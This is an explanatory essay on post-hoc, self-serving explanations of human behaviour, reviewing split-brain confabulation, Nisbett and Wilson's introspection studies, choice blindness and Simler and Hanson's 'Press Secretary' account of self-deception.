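# Counterfeit reasons: post-hoc explanations of our own behaviour

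## Invented reasons and the split-brain experiments

A counterfeit reason is an explanation that someone invents or selectively chooses for their own behaviour and presents as honest. The term comes from *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson's book about the motives people hide from others and from themselves. Simler and Hanson argue that people often do not know why they acted but give a reason anyway when asked, and that the reason tends to make them look good. They claim that any stated reason could be false and that "a great many are", but not that all are. Their first evidence comes from a small group of neurological patients whose surgeons had disconnected the two halves of their brains.

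### Motives, reasons and lies

Simler and Hanson use "motive" to mean the underlying cause of a person's behaviour, conscious or not, and "reason" to mean the verbal explanation the person gives. Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" wants to know the motive but can only be given a reason, which may be true, false or somewhere in between. For example, parents who say that an early bedtime is for the child's own good may believe it, and may be right, while leaving out that they want an hour of quiet.

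Rationalisation means making up such stories without consciously intending to deceive. Simler and Hanson note that neuroscientists sometimes call this confabulation, and they treat the two words as equivalent, though the emphasis differs slightly. Confabulation is a sincere but false account that fills a gap in the speaker's knowledge, and it need not justify anything. For example, a patient with amnesia who describes a breakfast that never happened is confabulating. Rationalisation means justifying one's own conduct. The split-brain cases are clearly confabulations, but it is less clear whether they amount to self-justification.

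A counterfeit reason differs from a lie in what the speaker knows. Suppose a guest leaves a party because he is bored. If he says he has a headache and knows he doesn't, he is lying. If he says he is leaving because he is tired, and believes it, he is giving a counterfeit reason. The host is equally misinformed in both cases, but the usual ways of catching a liar fail in the second, because the guest doesn't know the truth and so can't let it slip. Exposing a counterfeit reason requires knowing the real motive from another source, which is rarely available in ordinary life. The split-brain experimenters knew the real cause of their subjects' behaviour because they had supplied it themselves.

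### The surgery and the wiring

The corpus callosum is the largest nerve bundle joining the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to keep seizures from spreading across. For a time the operation seemed to have no effect on the mind. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga began testing these patients in the 1960s, in the laboratory of Roger Sperry. In an MPR News interview, *The roots of consciousness*, he recalled a joke by the memory researcher Karl Lashley that the corpus callosum was there "to keep the hemispheres from sagging". Ordinary conversation with a patient still reveals little. A 2024 review, *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited*, puts "social ordinariness" first among the features of the split-brain syndrome, meaning that the weaknesses show up only under sensitive tests.

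Those tests exploit the way the brain connects to the eyes, the hands and the mouth. Visual information from the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and information from the right of it goes to the left hemisphere. Each eye feeds both hemispheres, although Gazzaniga sometimes speaks loosely of showing a picture to one eye. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), he explains that each hemisphere can move the upper muscles of both arms, but only the opposite hemisphere controls a hand and its fingers. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. These divisions matter little while the callosum is intact, because information that reaches one hemisphere soon reaches the other. After the callosum is cut, most of the information stays in the hemisphere that received it.

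*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a typical set-up. The patient sat about a metre from a screen and stared at a dot in the middle. A projector with an electronic shutter showed a stimulus to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. In experiments of this kind, patients could name what appeared on the right. When something appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object. The 2020 review *Split-Brain* describes a filmed demonstration with a patient called Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" appeared on the left. In his spoken commentary, Joe showed no insight into why the hand had drawn it.

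### The chicken claw and the snow scene

Joe's hat shows that a hand can act on information that the speaking hemisphere lacks. In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux asked a patient to explain such an act. The patient, P.S., was a right-handed boy who had severe convulsions at about the age of two. His seizures returned at ten and resisted treatment, and surgeons cut his corpus callosum in January 1976.

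The experimenters showed P.S. two pictures at once. A chicken claw on the right reached his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left reached his right hemisphere. They asked him to look at a set of smaller pictures and point to the ones that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
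| Picture received | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Hand controlled | Right | Left |
| Card chosen | Chicken | Shovel |
| Able to answer aloud | Yes | No |

Both choices were correct. Gazzaniga then asked, "sort of confrontationally" as he told MPR News, why the boy had pointed to the chicken and the shovel. P.S. answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

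The speaking hemisphere had received the claw, and P.S. could see the cards and his left hand resting on the shovel. But that hemisphere had no information about the snow scene or about the choice, which the right hemisphere had made. Many causes would fit those facts, so the evidence justified only "I don't know", or at most a guess offered as a guess. Yet in a passage that Simler and Hanson quote, Gazzaniga stresses that P.S. gave his answer as a statement of fact, not "in a guessing vein".

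The patient chose the shovel because of the snow scene, but said it was for cleaning a dirty shed. This invented reason was plausible because shovels are used to clean sheds, the story drew on the only picture the left hemisphere had received, and it came straight after a true explanation of the other choice. A listener who didn't know about the snow scene would have had no more reason to doubt the second half of the answer than the first.

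Surgeons usually leave several smaller connections between the hemispheres in place, so all this depends on the snow scene not having crossed through one of them. There is direct evidence on this for P.S. LeDoux and colleagues asked him questions aloud with the key words missing, such as "Who blank?", and flashed the missing words to his right hemisphere. He spelled out his answers in Scrabble letters, mainly with his left hand, but could not name the flashed words on any of these trials. His spelled answers also sometimes differed from his spoken ones. Asked what job he would pick, he spelled out "automobile race", but in speech he said that he would be a draftsman.

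Scientific American also describes how Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone investigated another patient, in whom information seemed to pass between the hemispheres. When they flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, he drew a bow and arrow, as if his brain had combined the two words. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper rather than a tall building. Each hemisphere had controlled his writing hand in turn, so the words were combined only on the paper.

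### The command to walk

In another test, the experimenters gave the right hemisphere an order. Simler and Hanson describe a patient who was instructed to stand up and walk towards the door. When he got up, the researchers asked him aloud what he was doing, and he replied, "I wanted to go get a Coke." A psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024) gives the order as "Walk" and the reply as "I'm going into the house to get a Coke". *A little history goes a long way*, a 2020 history of research on consciousness, reports a similar case in which the command was "stand up" and the patient said he had needed to stretch. These answers are even harder to fault than the one about the shed, because people do get up to fetch drinks or stretch their legs, and only someone who knew about the command could tell that neither was the reason here.

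Simler and Hanson's retelling differs from the researchers' own accounts in several ways. They credit the experiments to Sperry and Gazzaniga and date them to the 1960s and early 1970s. Those names and dates are right for the work that first established the disconnection, but Gazzaniga credits the claw test to LeDoux and himself, and P.S. did not have his operation until 1976. Simler and Hanson also say the patient pointed to a word, whereas Gazzaniga describes pictures, and they leave out the right hand's choice of the chicken. They say the command to walk was given through the left ear, but *A little history goes a long way* describes the experimenters flashing written commands on the left side of the visual field.

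Most of this doesn't change the moral of the story, but how the command is delivered does matter. Each ear sends signals to both hemispheres, so speaking into the left ear is a poor way to keep a command from the left hemisphere. Flashing a word works much better, but only if the right hemisphere can read, and few can. Gazzaniga writes in Scientific American that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even the most rudimentary language. The claw test needs no reading, but the command tests do, so they rest on a much smaller pool of people than a reader of the book would suppose.

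### The interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux believed that a system in the left hemisphere had produced the answer about the shed, and they named it the "interpreter". It takes in whatever information is available to that hemisphere, including the sight of the person's own actions, and constructs an explanation that accounts for it. The 2019 paper *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* summarises the later view that the interpreter depends on inferential reasoning as well as language, and that its probable sites include the left ventral prefrontal cortex, parts of the left insula and the dorsal caudate. Gazzaniga thinks the mechanism is useful because people who look for the cause of an event can cope better if it happens again. Simler and Hanson are more interested in how it explains our behaviour to other people, and they call it the Press Secretary in that role.

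On this account, P.S. noticed no gap because the interpreter works the same way whether or not its information is complete. His left hemisphere had never registered the snow scene on the left of the screen, so it did not register that anything was missing. His story fitted the claw, the shovel and the pointing hand, which were all it had to explain.

One shed and a few commands are thin support for a general mechanism, and the later tests that Gazzaniga reports test it only indirectly. In one, by George Wolford of Dartmouth College, players predict whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80 per cent of the time, in random order. Healthy people try to work out a sequence that isn't there, and they are right 68 per cent of the time. A player who guessed "top" on a random 80 per cent of trials would be expected to get the same score (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2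 × 0.2 = 0.68). Always pressing "top" would score 80 per cent, and rats tend to learn to do that, as does the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient. The left hemisphere looks for a pattern and always offers a theory when the experimenter asks why.

Memory studies suggest something similar. Elizabeth Phelps, Janet Metcalfe and Margaret Funnell tested split-brain patients' memory of new material and found that the left hemisphere generated many false reports, while the right gave a more accurate account. In brain scans of healthy volunteers, Michael Miller saw activity in both hemispheres during false memories but only in the right during true ones. These results are consistent with a left hemisphere that completes patterns and fills in what is missing. However, they don't test whether healthy people misreport their motives, and the scans show only that a region is active, not that it is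 making something up.

### How far the cases reach

The experiments show that a person can give a fluent, specific and sincere explanation of their own act that is false, and sense nothing wrong. Gazzaniga drew a much larger conclusion, telling MPR News, "We do that all day long". Simler and Hanson are more careful at this point in their argument. They warn that confabulation in split-brain and stroke patients does not necessarily mean that healthy people do the same, since a damaged brain can be expected to do things it was never designed to do. The same warning applies to their other clinical example, in which some people whose left arm is paralysed after a right-hemisphere stroke deny that anything is wrong and say they are not moving the arm because of arthritis.

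Even if everyone has an interpreter, the split-brain experiments don't measure how often healthy people invent reasons. That depends on how often the causes of their behaviour fail to reach the interpreter, and Simler and Hanson say its explanations usually make good sense when information flows freely between the hemispheres. The experiments also don't show that people invent reasons to flatter themselves. P.S. had no ugly motive to hide, and his explanation about cleaning out a chicken shed did little to make him look good.

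The surgery may also remove a check on invented explanations. A 2014 review, *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, argues that the left hemisphere creates explanations to reduce uncertainty while the right works to resolve inconsistency. If that is correct, P.S.'s left hemisphere had lost this check as well as the right hemisphere's information, and a healthy person missing the same information might have hesitated.

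Myers (1984), in a Caltech thesis, lists the usual concerns about generalising from split-brain patients: the sample is small, individuals differ, and either the missing connections or the long epilepsy before surgery may have altered how the brain works. Myers still thought the patients in question were probably representative, because they had no significant damage elsewhere and had developed normally before the operation. That defence fits P.S. badly, because his early seizures started in the left temporal region and his right hemisphere had more language than LeDoux and colleagues had seen in any other split-brain patient. They presented him as evidence of "what can exist, rather than what necessarily exists normally". Patients can also change. J.W. began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery, so experimenters could no longer assume that his spoken answers came from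 the left.

Researchers have more recently disputed the disconnection itself. One group reported patients with a completely cut callosum who could respond with either hand to a stimulus on either side, and argued that control of action stays unified after the operation. If that held generally, the classic picture of two hemispheres unaware of each other would need revision, as would the best evidence for the interpreter. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025) tested a new cohort of adults one to six years after surgery and supported the classic picture. Every patient with a complete cut did well when the stimulus and response belonged to the same hemisphere and poorly when they did not. Another patient, whose surgeons had spared only the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, showed no disconnection.

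That last patient makes it harder to generalise from P.S. to healthy people. If a remnant of the callosum can carry enough information between the hemispheres, a healthy person, whose callosum is intact, will seldom be ignorant in the way P.S. was. When healthy people don't know their own motives, the cause must be something other than a cut between the hemispheres.

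## How healthy people explain their choices

P.S. gave a false reason because the hemisphere that spoke had never received the snow scene. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that healthy people can give false reasons even when they have seen the cause and know what they did, because they often cannot observe how the cause led to the action. On this account, when people are asked why they acted, they judge which cause would be plausible using a causal theory, a general belief about what makes people act. In one of the paper's examples, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked only that his worst enemies weren't at this one.

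This is a weaker claim than saying that most stated reasons are false, because a causal theory gives the right answer whenever the true cause is both noticeable and plausible. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know their own sensations and what they are attending to, and know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They doubt that people have introspective access to their mental processes, meaning knowledge of those processes that doesn't rest on evidence an outsider could use.

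### Stockings, detergents and cords

In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had affected them, virtually everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance". Nisbett and Wilson guess that shoppers hold off on choosing the first items they see in case something better comes along. They found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

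In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, eight such cues doubled the frequency of the target answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports did not match the real influence. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word 2.44 times as many students reported one as the cue had probably affected.

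The best evidence for causal theories is much older. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier gave some people a useless hint beforehand by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the moving cord had played no part. The twirled weight was the more plausible cause because it looked more like the solution.

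People can also mistake an effect for a cause, or credit a cause that did nothing. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other, but his appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same. Most students who saw the cold version found all three irritating and said this had made them dislike him. Since only his manner had changed, the dislike must have produced the irritation. In another study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

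Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in their studies. They chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, so the studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that they were no better than their subjects at predicting which influences would work. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have made them look silly. The hidden influence may also have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, and another cause may have mattered more. In the detergent example, if 10 per cent of people give the target answer without a cue and 20 per cent give it with one, about half of those who gave it after the cue would have done so anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may be the whole explanation, and for the others it may still be part of it, since a student who had never heard of Tide could not have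 named it.

A philosophical paper, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects to the usual reading of the stocking study. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper who says that the last pair seemed the sheerest may be describing her decision accurately, even though she doesn't know that the pair's position made it seem so. This is a fair defence of introspection, but her answer still fails as an account of her motive. The interviewer had asked why she chose that pair, and the difference in quality she cited did not exist.

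### The job applicant

If people rely on common beliefs about causes to explain their behaviour, an outsider with the same beliefs should explain it just as well. Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They independently varied whether the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether they told readers that they would meet her.

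Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then estimated how each detail had affected each rating. The true effect of a detail was the difference between the average ratings with and without it. Observers who had never seen the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they would like that person.

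| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Readers were almost perfectly accurate about what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence. But the observers' predictions for intelligence correlated .98 with the true effects, and the observers had not judged the applicant, so they had no judgement to introspect about. The readers could have answered correctly just from the common knowledge that good credentials suggest intelligence, so their accuracy is no evidence that they had observed their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, which this report calls the observer comparison. Under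 this test, a self-report must be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

A tie in this test doesn't prove that the readers lack access. A reader with perfect access and an observer with a good theory would both be right about intelligence. The case against access rests on the other three judgements, where the readers were wrong in the same way as the observers, but the statistics there are fragile because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −.31 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −.94 and .79. Averages can also hide private knowledge. Suppose half the readers liked the applicant more because she spilled the coffee, half liked her less, and all of them said so correctly. The average effect and the average report would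 both be close to zero.

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that several of these studies had used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report, which made the thesis impossible to falsify. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) added that similarity between subjects and observers is a confounded test of access. They thought that demand characteristics, the cues that tell people what an experimenter expects, could account for much of the evidence.

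### Reports made during the task

Nisbett and Wilson always asked their questions after the event, even if only seconds later. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) traces the inaccurate answers to this delay. In its model, people can report whatever they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Once it has left short-term memory, they must retrieve it from long-term memory, and they can only infer what they never attended to.

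People could hardly answer some of the questions without making an inference. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people took a harmless pill before receiving electric shocks, and the experimenter told them that it would cause palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as people who had no pill to blame for these symptoms. The experimenter then told them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon point out that people could not have remembered the answer, because each had been in only one condition of the experiment and had not compared themselves at the time with people in the other.

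Reports made during a task can be very accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated a rule before placing each card, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They also noticed that, in Maier's results, the people who failed to mention the moving cord were those who said the solution had come to them in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step remembered the hint. This suggests that some people had intermediate steps to report and others did not, though it doesn't explain why those who saw the twirling weight credited it with helping them.

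Thinking aloud can also change the thinking it is meant to report. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) compared it with silent work on four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when people chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Reports given immediately after a problem showed substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. This matters for everyday explanations because people ask "Why did you do that?" afterwards.

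### Defending the wrong photograph

The stocking study shows that shoppers as a group were wrong about their reasons, but not which ones were, because some would have chosen the rightmost pair even if it had been placed elsewhere. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect the error in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

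People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Including switches they reported in interviews afterwards brought the total to no more than 26 per cent. They noticed more when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted such a switch. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

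Some of the reasons were demonstrably false. One person who had chosen a blonde woman said they had picked her for her dark hair, which only the substituted face had. Other reasons fit only the original face, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to assign to either face. Independent raters found that people explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had. This result shows only that a listener can't tell the two kinds of explanation apart. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading", on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs to be argued for, but the result doesn't establish that ordinary explanations are invented too.

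Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that nobody had a research programme continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. Choice blindness has since become one, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes it as replicated in various domains. Detection rates vary widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 per cent of switches between neutral faces and 18 per cent of switches between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5 per cent of 264 alterations to their earlier ratings.

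The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about 10 per cent of the manipulations at the time, but 55 to 58 per cent when the experimenters asked afterwards. Either the question put the idea into their heads or many had noticed and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* supports the second possibility. It found signs in people's pupils and behaviour that they had detected switches without saying so, and concludes that many participants are not "choice blind" at all. Someone who notices the switch and still defends the wrong face is being polite or lying, not confabulating. Johansson and colleagues had tried to rule this out in 2005 by telling people about the trick, letting them sort through the photographs, and counting detections even from people who also wrongly identified unswitched pictures. Some sincere confabulation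 probably remains, but the proportion of unreported switches overstates it.

### Choosing homes and films

In most of these experiments, the experimenters hid the cause or made it seem irrelevant. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know how much weight they give to information they can plainly see. The five studies included 1,144 people, 421 of them observers. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The film choices had a real consequence, because participants later had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked.

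The researchers then worked out from the choices how much each attribute had counted. In the standard model, a home's total value is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉, where *xᵢ* is the home's score on attribute *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight the person gives that attribute. The person tends to choose the home with the higher total. Only 40 per cent of participants fitted this model. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or counting every attribute they cared about equally. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts, and argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's awareness by assuming that everybody followed the standard model.

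After their last choice, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for estimating that person's weights accurately. 147 decision scientists also predicted how the participants choosing homes would do.

| Average correlation with the fitted weights | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
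|---|---|---|---|
| People who made the choices | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Observers | about .63 | not tested | about .32 |
| Experts' average prediction | .44 | .44 | not asked |

Only three of the experts predicted a correlation as high as .80, and none went higher. The task was easy for some participants, since about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. The averages are still .75, .82 and .52 without them and the smaller number who did the same with films. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. The experts had predicted 36 per cent, which was about right for homes.

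Much of this is what Nisbett and Wilson would expect. The attributes were on the screen and were obvious reasons for choosing a home, so a report based on a causal theory should often be correct. The comparison with observers conflicts with their account. The observers had far more to go on than those in the job-applicant study, and they were paid for accuracy when the participants were not, yet they were clearly less accurate than the participants. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation. They can't rule out that people drew on memories of past choices or on theories about their own tastes, but participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and other demographic characteristics did no better than other observers.

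Nisbett and Wilson could reply that the participants knew which attributes they had been attending to, and that their thesis had always allowed for this kind of knowledge. This would save the thesis but greatly limit its reach. A friend who asks why someone chose a home usually wants to know what they were looking for in one, so a thesis that grants people this knowledge leaves many everyday reasons unchallenged. The reply would also support Smith and Miller's complaint that the line between what people can and can't report shifts to suit the evidence.

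But the new studies could not have detected anything like the stocking effect. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two options, and asked only about the nine attributes. If people had leaned towards the option on the right, the lean would have looked like random noise in their choices, and they could not have reported it on the questionnaire. The two sets of results are therefore compatible on this point, since a shopper may know that she wanted the sheerest stockings without knowing why the last pair looked sheerest to her.

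This doesn't reconcile all the findings, because the students who disliked the cold teacher had noticed his accent and still misjudged its role. The students gave a single impression of a person, whereas the participants choosing homes saw the same nine criteria 100 times and were told to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues concede that few real choices are laid out in tables and that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has spelled out for them. They also warn that in social choices people may not want to know about their biases or admit them. Nisbett and Wilson had deliberately kept self-esteem out of most of their studies, so the shoppers who praised one of four identical pairs of stockings had little to gain by it.

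## Why invented reasons would flatter: Simler and Hanson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people give false reasons because they don't know the true ones, and that any plausible reason will do. Simler and Hanson add that people can gain from not knowing. Someone unaware of a selfish motive can sincerely give a respectable reason, and listeners are more likely to believe it. If they are right, invented reasons should tend to make the speaker look good. The split-brain and stocking experiments could not test this.

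### Why ignorance would pay

Many social norms forbid an intention rather than an act. Being nice to the boss is fine, but being nice in order to win favours is sucking up. A man accused of this can deny the motive, but his accusers can partly infer it by watching his face, comparing his words with what he said last week and checking whether his behaviour fits his story. Lying to them is hard work, and fear of exposure may make him sweat or make his voice crack. If he sincerely believes that his motives are pure, he doesn't have to keep a false story straight or fear exposure. In an experiment in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, people whom the researchers had led to deceive themselves reported less mental effort than people led to deceive others, which gives this part of the argument some support.

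The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers summed up the idea as "We deceive ourselves the better to deceive others." Simler and Hanson connect it to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on games in which the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. In such games, a player can gain by knowing less. Simler and Hanson quote the psychologist Robert Kurzban, who writes that "Ignorance is at its most useful when it is most public." For example, a kidnap victim may be safer if she hasn't seen her kidnapper's face, because he has less to fear from releasing her, but this protects her only if he believes she can't identify him.

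Simler and Hanson contrast this with an older view, which they trace to Sigmund and Anna Freud, that self-deception protects people from anxiety or preserves their self-esteem. They object that evolution could have made people less anxious without distorting their beliefs, and compare the Freudian mind to someone who tries to warm a house by pointing a blow-dryer at the thermostat. Their objection doesn't refute the older view, since evolution often produces clumsy solutions, and a flattering belief could both comfort the person who holds it and mislead other people.

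False beliefs also lead to bad decisions. A general who erases a mountain range from his map still can't march through it. Simler and Hanson answer that the mind consists of many partly separate systems, or modules, so one system can act on accurate information that another never receives. They cite blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex insist that they can't see a card but guess what is on it better than chance. A similar division would let someone pursue status while sincerely denying any interest in it. Blindsight shows that such a division is possible, but in blindsight an injury causes the gap, and the missing information is not embarrassing.

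### The Press Secretary

Simler and Hanson call the interpreter in its outward role the Press Secretary, a name they take from Kurzban, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. A president's press secretary learns what the policy is and has to defend it, but can't change it and may not know why the president chose it. Haidt points out that a press secretary never responds to a good objection by suggesting that the government rethink the policy. Some of the secretary's answers rest on inside information and others are educated guesses, but the secretary gives both with the same authority. Not knowing the president's real reasons is an advantage, because the secretary can't reveal them by accident.

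Simler and Hanson then claim that the conscious self is the Press Secretary. On this view, the part of the mind that a person calls "I" mostly defends decisions made elsewhere, although people think of themselves as the president who makes and announces them. They support this with a statement by Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, that people explain their responses no more accurately than a stranger from the same culture would. Wilson's statement is too strong, because Morris and colleagues' participants described their own choices better than paid observers did. People may still be ignorant of their embarrassing motives, but they seem well informed about many ordinary ones.

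The comparison also leaves out who decides what the spokesman may know. In a government, an official who knows the whole story can withhold the damaging parts. A mind would need some process that sorts motives by how they would look to other people. Simler and Hanson suggest that feelings do this sorting. People dwell on flattering information because it makes them proud, and they learn to turn away from unflattering information because it brings a pang of shame. Simler and Hanson call the result self-discretion, and it need not involve any false belief. For example, someone who wants the upper hand in a conversation may feel only a vague unease that goes away once they have it. But shame doesn't reliably keep information out of mind, since many people's most embarrassing memories keep coming back for years.

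### Half-truths

Simler and Hanson both offer themselves as examples. Hanson used to say that his main goal as an academic was to get his ideas "out there" for the sake of intellectual progress. Then he noticed that he felt annoyed and cheated when his ideas spread without his name on them. Someone who cared only about progress would have been pleased, so he concluded that he wanted personal prestige at least as much.

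Shortly after his 23rd birthday, Simler learned that he had Crohn's disease, a chronic illness of the gut. He avoided talking about it outside his family and close friends, and told himself he was a "private person". Later he began a strict diet without processed foods or refined carbohydrates, and became proud of it. He was then happy to tell people about the illness, because it let him boast about the diet.

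Both men's original reasons were partly true, since Hanson does want his ideas to spread and Simler is a private person. Simler and Hanson think such half-truths are among the most effective rationalisations. The speaker picks an acceptable motive and omits an ugly one. A speaker or listener who checks the stated reason will find evidence for it. This makes a half-truth harder to expose than the split-brain patient's story about the chicken shed, in which the stated cause played no part.

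In each case, the stated reason predicted behaviour or feelings that didn't occur. Simler and Hanson apply the same method to people who download films and music illegally and say that faceless corporations take most of the money anyway. Most of these people wouldn't steal a CD from a large shop, which is just as faceless, so Simler and Hanson infer that their real reason is the low risk of getting caught. That doesn't follow, because downloaders may think that copying a file is less wrong than taking a disc the shop could have sold. Simler's case also has another possible explanation, which is that he became less private as he got used to his illness. Hanson's case is the most convincing, because he reports an annoyance that his stated goal can't explain.

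Simler and Hanson admit having to "relax our standards of proof" for examples like these, and they appeal to readers' common sense and experience. They also concede that a particular reason can almost never be shown to be counterfeit. The cases illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it.

### Laboratory evidence of invention

The chapter's laboratory evidence is stronger, but most of it concerns something else. In one study the book describes, researchers gave people three boxes of laundry detergent to try on delicate clothes. The boxes were yellow, blue, and blue with splashes of yellow, but all three held the same detergent. People said the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and ruined their clothes, and the one in the blue box left their clothes dirty. They described the results of the third as "fine" or "wonderful".

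These people were wrong about why they preferred the third detergent, but liking a colourful box is nothing to be ashamed of. Like the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs, the detergent study shows that people invent reasons, but not that the invented reasons flatter them. Testing for flattery requires a motive that people would be ashamed to admit.

### Embarrassing choices

In 1979, the psychologist Melvin Snyder and his colleagues asked people to choose between two places to watch a film, one of them next to a person with a visible disability. People avoided the disabled person more often when the two places showed different films, because they could tell themselves or others that they preferred the other film. When both places showed the same film, avoiding the disabled person would have looked like prejudice. This suggests that people act on an ugly motive more readily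 when they have a respectable reason. It doesn't show whether they believed the reason, because someone who knew their real motive would also wait for a good excuse.

Time's *Reading Swimsuit Issues "For the Articles"* describes how Zoe Chance and Michael Norton studied the reasons people give. They offered male college students a choice between two sports magazines, one with a swimsuit issue and the other with an issue on the year's top ten athletes. In half the cases the swimsuit issue had long, in-depth articles, and in the other half it had more stories, but shorter ones. Nearly three quarters of the students chose the swimsuit issue, and they said they wanted a sports magazine with whichever length of article it happened to have.

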